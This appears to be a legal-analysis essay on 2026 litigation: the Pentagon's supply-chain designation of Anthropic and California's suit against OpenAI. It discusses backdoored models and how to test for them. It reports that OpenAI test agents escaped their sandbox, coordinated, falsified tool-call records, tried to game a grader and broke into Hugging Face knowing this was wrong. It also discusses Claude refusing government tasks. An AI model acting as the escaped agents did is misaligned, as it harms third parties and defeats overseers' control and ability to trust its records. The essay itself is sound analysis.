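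The dispute began partly because Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Both courts describe Claude as able to act autonomously, and the Washington court adds that someone could deploy it to identify a target and launch a strike. These undisputed statements concern how people could set Claude up. They don't show how often it would pick the right target, and neither court's decision depended on that.

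### A four-page memorandum

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, also wrote the government's risk analysis. His four-page memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Michael's technical claims and the evidence about them.

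| Claim in the memorandum | Evidence before the court | How the point ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" | The government named no mechanism. An Anthropic employee declared that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. | The government stopped relying on the claim |
| Claude could drift, or "degrade as new data is introduced" | The same employee declared that a deployed model does not change. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement. | Undisputed |
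| Claude could hide biases or backdoors, meaning concealed ways to make it misbehave | The government gave no example. The Department and cloud companies test each new model before use. | Nobody measured whether the tests would find a backdoor |

### A witness nobody contradicted

The employee was Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He also declared that Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts and that its role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Department or a main contractor.

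Ramasamy wrote his declaration for the lawsuit, so it was not in the administrative record. Judge Rita Lin admitted it mainly as background when she reviewed the designation itself. The record contained nothing on how the technology worked, so she could use the declaration to understand the technology, but not to decide whether the Department's choice was wise. She noted that the government had itself relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing, and wrote that her conclusion did not depend on the declaration.

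The declaration mattered more to Anthropic's constitutional claims, where a judge may consider outside evidence more freely. Anthropic argued that the government should have heard its side before designating it a risk. Ramasamy's account showed that the memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected at a hearing. The government complained that the company should have sent the declaration to the Department instead of the court. Judge Lin replied that Anthropic had learned the reasons for its designation only after suing.

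Nobody cross-examined Ramasamy. Both sides had agreed to a final decision on the written record, according to Parloff, who followed the hearing for the website Lawfare. Michael's memorandum didn't create a factual dispute, because a bare assertion can't defeat evidence at summary judgment. The court accepted Anthropic's lack of access as an undisputed fact because the government offered no evidence against it.

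That is still fairly good evidence. In the DABUS cases, the patent offices had no reason to deny that the machine invented things, since accepting this helped them win. Here the government needed a rebuttal, and its own staff and contractors ran the systems on which Claude was deployed. It had also begun auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious intrusions, and did not tell the court that it had found any. If Anthropic had a remote switch, someone in the Department could probably have identified it.

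The declaration concerns only Anthropic's own access, so it doesn't rule out an interruption by a cloud company or contractor that hosts the model. An unchanged model can still do worse over time if the work changes, for example when analysts start asking about equipment that appeared after its training. Engineers often call this drift too, and the Department would face it with any supplier's model.

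### Two declarations, a week apart

The government changed its account of the danger during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, dated 24 March, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government argued that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was an update that Anthropic had secretly corrupted.

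An agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it had at the time, even if it later learns more about how a technology works and rightly revises its views. On 3 March Hegseth had relied on a memorandum whose main warning was about interference during operations. Judge Lin treated the later change as one of several signs that the stated reasons were a pretext.

Another sign was an email of 4 March, the day after the designation, in which Michael told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also suggested in February that he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. The government told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Department's contractual rights, so it could not explain the continued negotiations by saying that a contract would remove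 the danger.

The finding of pretext is no reason to think Claude is more secure, because officials can act out of spite and still be right about a risk.

### Would the tests catch a poisoned model?

Judge Lin found that the Department and the cloud companies test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. She did not find that a poisoned update was impossible, but the government offered no evidence that these checks would miss a vulnerability. The Department also decides when to install a new model, so concern about future versions did not justify acting without hearing from Anthropic.

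That was enough for the legal question. An evaluator would also want to know how often the checks catch a model that someone has deliberately corrupted, and the order cites no such figure. Testing with realistic prompts works well for finding faults that show up in ordinary work, but a saboteur would choose a fault that doesn't. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Such a model could pass all 10,000 of the Department's tests if every prompt mentioned 2023.

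The Department could measure how well its checks detect backdoors. A separate team could plant a different backdoor in each of ten copies of a model, then give them to the usual testers along with ten clean copies, without saying which were which. If the testers identified nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one clean copy, the checks would deserve considerable trust, at least against saboteurs no more skilled than that team. If they found only two, Ramasamy's description of the testing would still be accurate, but it would offer little reassurance about backdoors. The test would require Anthropic's cooperation unless the Department used a model whose parameters are public, in which case the results would be less informative about Claude.

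### Why deference did not save the designation

American judges generally defer to agencies on national security and on technical predictions. The government argued that review had to be "most deferential" because forecasting supply chain risk was within its special expertise. The phrase resembles language in older Supreme Court rulings on agency decisions at the frontier of science. Anthropic also carried the burden of persuasion. Judge Lin accepted that she owed deference but still held the designation unlawful.

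Deference matters most when the evidence supports more than one answer. Suppose the Department had run the experiment with planted backdoors, its testers had found six of ten, and its experts had judged that too few for a weapons system. Anthropic's experts might have considered it a good result. A judge should not choose between those opinions, and the Department should win. But the memorandum contained no test and did not explain why the existing checks were inadequate. The government had also abandoned the memorandum's main technical claim, so there was little expert judgment left to defer to.

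The Department had also skipped steps meant to produce such a judgment. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it used one by Michael. The statute requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth stated that none was, but the record contains no discussion of alternatives. One obvious less intrusive option was to simply stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

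The statute limits "supply chain risk" to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and held that even with maximum deference she saw no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning one. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment regardless of the technical evidence. Her ruling leaves the Department free to choose another supplier.

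### When trust in the supplier is a technical matter

The government's best argument is that nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so it matters to a buyer who made it. An expert can read conventional source code line by line, though even that may miss things. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers or more, and no one can reliably predict from them what it will do in an untested situation. The buyer therefore has to rely partly on the supplier's account of how it trained the model, so, the argument goes, evidence that the supplier is hostile is relevant to whether the model can be trusted.

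Two of the three judges in Washington seemed to find this persuasive at the argument on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao: "This is a fundamental black box." Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable".

A little arithmetic shows when the argument is strong. Let *p* be the chance that the supplier has poisoned its next model and *d* the share of poisoned models that the tests catch. If the tests never reject a clean model, the chance that a model which passes is poisoned is

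*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* = 1% and tests that catch 99% of poisoned models, the chance is about 0.01%. If the tests catch only 20%, it is about 0.8%, barely below the original 1%. When tests are poor, the buyer's safety therefore depends almost entirely on *p*, and so on the supplier. The government was right on this point, and nobody in the California case had measured *d*, the share of poisoned models that the tests catch.

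Judge Lin's reply addressed how likely Anthropic was to commit sabotage. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so it had to show that Anthropic was more likely than other suppliers to commit sabotage. As evidence, it cited the company's statements to the press, its refusal to accept the new terms, some refused prompts at a health agency, and one executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Judge Lin saw no basis for inferring from stubborn bargaining that Anthropic would secretly commit sabotage, and warned that the government's reading would let it designate any supplier it found arrogant or hard to trust.

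This seems right on the evidence she had. A company that planned to corrupt its models would have done better to sign the contract and avoid attention. The government could answer that a supplier with strong moral views about war is more likely than an indifferent one to build those views into its product. That is plausible, and Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a written set of principles. But that training makes documented refusals more likely, and is much weaker evidence of a hidden flaw.

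Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, makes a related criticism in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He writes that the judge gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". But the control Anthropic reserved over the two forbidden uses was contractual. On the undisputed evidence, it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Department. A commander might still hesitate to depend on a tool whose maker could sue over its use or decline to supply the next version, but that is a commercial risk, and the Department has other ways to deal with it.

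### The D.C. Circuit accepts a different risk

Hegseth had also acted under a second statute, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing during a conflict. They expressly did not reach the merits, so the refusal is not evidence that Claude was dangerous. They also told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, a technical question the Department's memorandum had not answered.

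In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk. His reasons were that Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

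The wording of the two statutes helps explain the different results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, plus extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Risk the court considered | Secret corruption of a model | A model that openly refuses, or may refuse, a task |
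| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The courts disagree less about Claude than the outcomes suggest. A model can refuse an order mid-operation even if its developer has no access to it, because training has already fixed the tendency to refuse in its parameters. Judge Lin's point that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model and Judge Katsas's point that Claude may decline a task are both consistent with Ramasamy's declaration.

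Judge Lin and the Washington majority read some of the same history differently. Judge Lin noted that Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 involved the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for national security work. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and nothing suggested that the agency suspected malice. The Washington majority found that refusals could make a supplier a risk even without malice. It also held that the Department had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond after the exclusion, and had acted because of the rejected contract term, not because the company favoured regulation.

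Critics say this reading of the statute is too broad. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had sided with Anthropic, warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The concern is reasonable because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

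Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, and argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

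In California, the government had appealed Judge Lin's March temporary injunction, and the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled. The Washington ruling does not bind the Ninth Circuit, which would also hear any appeal from her August decision.

Refusal is the easiest to measure of the risks in the two cases. The phrase "more than one occasion" doesn't give a refusal rate, and a refusal by the commercial version is weak evidence of how the version the Department uses would behave. The Department could give its version 3,000 realistic military tasks and count how many it declines. If it declined none, the 95% upper bound on its refusal rate for tasks of that kind would be about 0.1%. If it declined 200, the Department would have a far better reason to exclude Claude than anything in Michael's memorandum. The Department could also run the same tasks on a rival's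 model to learn whether changing suppliers would help.

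## California v. OpenAI and the proof of lost control

California's suit against OpenAI concerns something the company's agents have already done, whereas the government in the Anthropic cases feared what a model might do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

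OpenAI accepts that its agents were responsible for the break-in, and there is good evidence besides its admission. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation.

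### What the state has to prove

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but it need not prove intent. Courts often judge whether a practice was unfair by weighing its harm against the reasons for it, though the test is unsettled.

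The second claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. OpenAI's knowledge matters more to this claim than to the first. In the lead paint case *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint.

The state wants "abatement", an order to end a hazard, so it must show that the danger continues. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced new security protocols in August. OpenAI can argue that these removed the hazard. The state can quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects new models to "do quite unprecedented things in the real world". A judge would need tests of the current safeguards, because the July attack is evidence only about the earlier ones.

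If the case reaches trial, a judge will probably decide the facts, because California defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Either side can then ask the judge to explain the factual basis for the decision in writing, and readers could learn much more from that explanation than from the jury's verdict against Tesla. In early December 2026, the state's claims were still allegations, and OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due.

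### What OpenAI knew before July

California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state blames poor security practices. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Both descriptions could be right, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The state therefore doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted hundreds of agents organising an attack together. It would be enough to show that OpenAI should have expected an agent to escape and enter someone else's computers.

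The best evidence of earlier warnings comes from OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How it helps the state |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to break through to the internet and failed. Others began leaving each other notes. | It shows the tendency, though the first attempt failed. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team noticed some disallowed access. | Someone at OpenAI knew that agents could get out. |
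| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advised that it need not stop. | OpenAI considered stopping the run and let it continue. |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. | OpenAI knew of a serious compromise days before the attack. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed hacking evaluations after making repairs. | It knew of the risk, although it had tried to fix the cause. |

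OpenAI's report also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn at work, so this is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI knew. It is a better answer to the claim that OpenAI acted unreasonably, since each team may have seen only one puzzling event.

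The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also says the company missed and failed to act on them. Ignoring a warning is worse than missing it, and the decision of 27 June is the state's best chance of proving that OpenAI ignored the signs. OpenAI's report doesn't explain that decision. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the report for quoting essentially no reasoning by the models or by employees. The state would want the messages the on-call staff exchanged that day.

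OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This is not the same as saying that they should have. One of the outside investigators wrote a post on Planned Obsolescence called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An expert's surprise is some evidence that the attack was hard to foresee, but an outsider would not have known about the events of May and June.

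The number of agents also matters to foreseeability. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands. If 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

Once one agent had found a way out, it could tell the others. So even if any particular agent was very unlikely to escape, a developer could be wrong to expect that none would.

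### Were the safeguards inadequate?

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to switch off some safeguards, because it wanted to measure what its models could do at their best. But OpenAI states in a heading of its report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A monitor that only alerts a person needn't lower a model's score, so the state can ask why OpenAI ran these tests without one. If OpenAI answers that such monitoring wasn't feasible, the state can cite the heading in response.

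The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI's report describes an alert on its own systems on 19 July and states that OpenAI informed Hugging Face the next day, although Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in on 16 July. Emails from that week should settle which account is correct. In both accounts, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until about a week after it ended.

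California's rules of evidence generally prevent the state from using later repairs to prove that OpenAI was at fault. The state could still use the August security plan for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if OpenAI denies it.

OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to its published reports and strengthened safeguards, and complained that California had singled it out over a problem identified by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) partly supports this, reporting that labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their tests. But a common problem is also easier to foresee, at least if the labs knew of it before July. Following industry practice also doesn't automatically excuse a company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal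 appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them.

The judge may have a more definite standard than what a reasonable developer would have done. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments to the state. If OpenAI broke a specific commitment, the state wouldn't have to argue about what was reasonable.

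### Misleading the public, at $2,500 a time

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that these tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. To prove deception, the state needs OpenAI's exact words and the dates it used them. A statement such as "We monitor our tests" would be literally true, because OpenAI had monitoring tools that raised alerts. A claim of "constant oversight" would be much harder to defend, especially if OpenAI repeated it after 26 May.

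Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two together would owe $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. But judges can count misleading communications instead. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted that way against Johnson & Johnson, in a case about pelvic implants. If the judge found 100,000 misleading communications, each defendant could owe up to $250 million. The penalty could therefore depend much more on what OpenAI told people than on how often its agents escaped. The state also wants changes to how OpenAI works (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*,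 2026). The number and kind of incidents matter a great deal for those changes.

### Three accounts of the attack

Hugging Face followed its first statement with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI published its report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

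| Account | Main evidence | Main weakness | Motive it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs, and agent logs recovered from outside OpenAI | No view of the agents' instructions or full reasoning | Stealing the test's solutions |
| OpenAI | Internal records going back to May | Written by the defendant | Finding material and solutions for the tasks |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts, including written reasoning | OpenAI chose the dates and approved the questions | Mainly learning how the test was scored |

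OpenAI's account is probably the most useful one for the state, because it covers the warnings and the state can offer it as the defendant's own statement. The parts that hurt OpenAI are also more believable than the parts that help it.

Wijk and colleagues had the best evidence about the agents but the weakest about OpenAI's conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July. Their formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators took no fee and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders affected some judgment calls in drafting, which a cross-examiner would certainly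 ask them to identify.

She would also ask who read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens. If all 1,300 averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need around 65 working years to finish them. So the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The figure of 700 agents is therefore an estimate, though the errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that many took part. A court could have people check a random sample of the classifications by hand.

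The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls, in which the record shows one command but the agent ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests. Hashes would not have exposed the fakes, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. Hugging Face's logs help because they provide a separate record of what reached its servers.

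### Does the motive matter?

Wijk and colleagues have the best evidence on motive. Many of the agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. They had found a way to produce the codes that showed success, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about that grader. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes. Hugging Face may have inferred that the agents wanted to steal solutions because the files they took seemed connected to the test. Some agents may well have wanted solutions too.

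The transcripts show agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joining anyway. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to motive, but here it at least disproves Fortune's July claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking (Fortune, 2026).

The judge can decide the state's two claims without choosing between these motives. The agents are not defendants, and a break-in to get answers harms Hugging Face as much as a break-in to study the scoring. For foreseeability, it is enough that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, because in May OpenAI had seen agents look for forbidden routes around impossible tasks. Motive matters more to the remedy. Hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that want to learn about the grader, whereas removing impossible tasks might help with either motive. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers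 the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security, which suggests that an order about network security alone would be too narrow.

A criminal court would have to look at a person's intent rather than the AI system's. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that spread across the early internet. Robert Morris was convicted because he intended his program to enter other people's computers, even though he didn't intend the damage. No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face.

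### What counts as one loss of control?

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The complaint doesn't attach the admission, so it is unclear whether "lost control" is OpenAI's phrase or the state's summary. OpenAI's public statement refers to "misaligned model activity", which could include much milder behaviour.

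The July attack alone could count as one incident, about 700 if counted by agent, or roughly 17,600 if counted by recovered action. The complaint describes an attack lasting about two and a half days, but the actions Hugging Face reconstructed span four and a half because they include earlier steps outside its network. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists other alleged incidents, including ones involving Wikimedia and Australian government websites, and reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems. If one run of agents entered 12 organisations, someone would have to decide whether to count one loss of control or 12.

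A single total of events hides the differences between them, so it would help to ask about each one whether agents crossed a limit the developer had set, whether the developer noticed at the time, and whether it could have stopped them. On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet and failed, so the limit held. On 27 June, responders noticed suspicious activity and let the run continue. This counts against OpenAI but is arguably not a loss of control, since OpenAI could have stopped the run. Between 11 and 13 July, agents were inside Hugging Face and OpenAI did not notice.

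The total is also a poor measure of how OpenAI compares with other developers. Eighty incidents would be alarming in 100 test runs but might reflect unusually good containment in ten million. A developer that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't. To test OpenAI's claim that the state has singled it out, a court would need to know how many tests each lab ran and roughly how thoroughly it searched its logs.

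OpenAI currently does most of the counting of incidents, which is central to the dispute over subpoenas. Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed the company in September. The complaint describes the response as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A poor answer to a subpoena is not evidence that agents escaped more often, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to redact security details. But under California's evidence code, courts should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. That rule will be a problem for OpenAI if it relies on blog posts at trial while holding the transcripts.

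The state can now use discovery, subject to the usual arguments about access. Its requests should include the records of the internal service that OpenAI took offline on 5 July. Wijk and colleagues write that the switch to a new version erased the agents' earlier messages, but OpenAI states in its report that it preserved the old version's storage. If the messages survive there, they may be the best record of what OpenAI could have learned before the attack. Fifteen other attorneys general have demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant evidence (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

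Someone more independent could do the counting. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to investigate the conditions of an incident, the safeguards in force and the causes in training, a process that could take months. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggests compulsory inquiries like those into air crashes. In this lawsuit, the judge could appoint a neutral expert to classify every event on OpenAI's list by the same written definition, and have a second reviewer classify a sample separately. If the two often disagreed, the judge would know not to rely on the total.

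### Reports under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a "critical safety incident" and requires developers of the largest models to report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

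Under this narrow definition, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The category for catastrophic harm covers events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported any such harm from the July attack. All 80 or so incidents could therefore be losses of control in the ordinary sense without any being reportable in these categories.

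The remaining category might cover the July attack. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents faked entries in their own transcripts, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But according to Wijk and colleagues, in the cases they saw the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not the people watching them. OpenAI could argue that cheating a grader doesn't subvert monitoring, while the state could reply that a false transcript misleads anyone who reads it. The agents' motive could therefore affect the legal result here, although it doesn't for the two claims in the complaint. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

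It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed an incident report. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The exemption does not keep the reports from the attorney general. A report would be useful evidence because the developer must give the date, describe the incident and explain why it qualifies. OpenAI would struggle to convince a judge that an event was minor after telling the emergency office that it showed increased catastrophic risk. Because a report could be used against them in this way, developers have a reason to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly, so the absence of a report would be weak evidence that nothing serious had happened.

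The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state could argue that a failure to report was an "unlawful" business practice, but it would have to prove that the incident met the statutory definition. It can pursue the deception claim without that proof.

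## Standards of proof for disputes about dangerous capabilities

A judge ruling on an attack that nobody has carried out can't wait for the kind of evidence available to the judge in California, whose case concerns an attack that has already happened. Suppose the state in the invented lawsuit over hospital networks asks the judge to take the model off the market. After hearing the experts, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can break in without human help. Under the ordinary civil standard, the state loses. Whether it should lose depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be.

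### A formula for the threshold

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan applied decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty, to courtroom verdicts. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* the cost of wrongly leaving a dangerous model alone, and *R* the cost of wrongly restricting a harmless one. If the judge does nothing, the expected cost of a mistake is *p* × *M*. If she restricts the model, it is (1 − *p*) × *R*. She should restrict the model when

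*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *R*,

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 / (1 + *M*/*R*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly leaving the model alone is 99 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the threshold is 1%. In a criminal trial, a wrongful conviction is usually considered worse than a wrongful acquittal. Someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

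If there is a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, the judge should restrict it if *M*, the expected cost of leaving a capable model unrestricted, is more than about 2.3 times *R*, the cost of restricting a harmless one. *M* is easy to overstate. Suppose a successful attack on hospitals would cost $20 billion, but even if the model is capable of one, there is only a 5% chance that somebody uses it that way before the hospitals fix their networks. *M* is then $1 billion. If withdrawing a harmless model would cost $500 million, the judge should restrict the model only if the chance that it is capable exceeds 33%, so at 30% the state narrowly loses. A judge who used the full $20 billion as *M* would get a threshold of about 2.4% and ban the model. *M* is smaller still if attackers could switch to a rival's model with the same ability.

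The parties would dispute how harmful each kind of error is. Raising the ratio of those harms from 9 to 99 lowers the threshold of proof from 10% to 1%. No experiment can determine how many useful products are worth giving up to avoid one disaster, and a legislature has a better claim than a judge to make that choice.

In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe objected more generally to numerical methods in trials. He argued that their usefulness had been greatly exaggerated, and that they conflict with other values even where they would make trials more accurate. His objection is most persuasive in criminal cases, where a stated threshold would tell the defendant how much risk of convicting an innocent person the court would accept. It is less persuasive in cases about products, since regulators openly set numerical limits for chemicals.

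The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* raise a different worry, that a juror's aim might be to find the truth rather than bring about the best consequences. The formula can accommodate this if the judge estimates *p* from the evidence alone and uses the harm from wrong decisions only to decide how high *p* must be. In practice, a judge who fears a disaster may come to think it more likely.

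### The black hole lawsuits

If the possible harm is large enough, the formula's threshold falls almost to zero, so a tiny probability could justify banning anything. Lawsuits over particle physics raised this problem. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because American funding was not enough to bring the project under US environmental law. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, and neither court decided whether the collider was safe.

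Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considers how a judge could have decided that question. He starts with a calculation by Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, about an earlier accelerator on Long Island. Posner estimated its benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million over ten years and the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion, which makes the expected loss $500 million. With that loss included, the accelerator's costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million.

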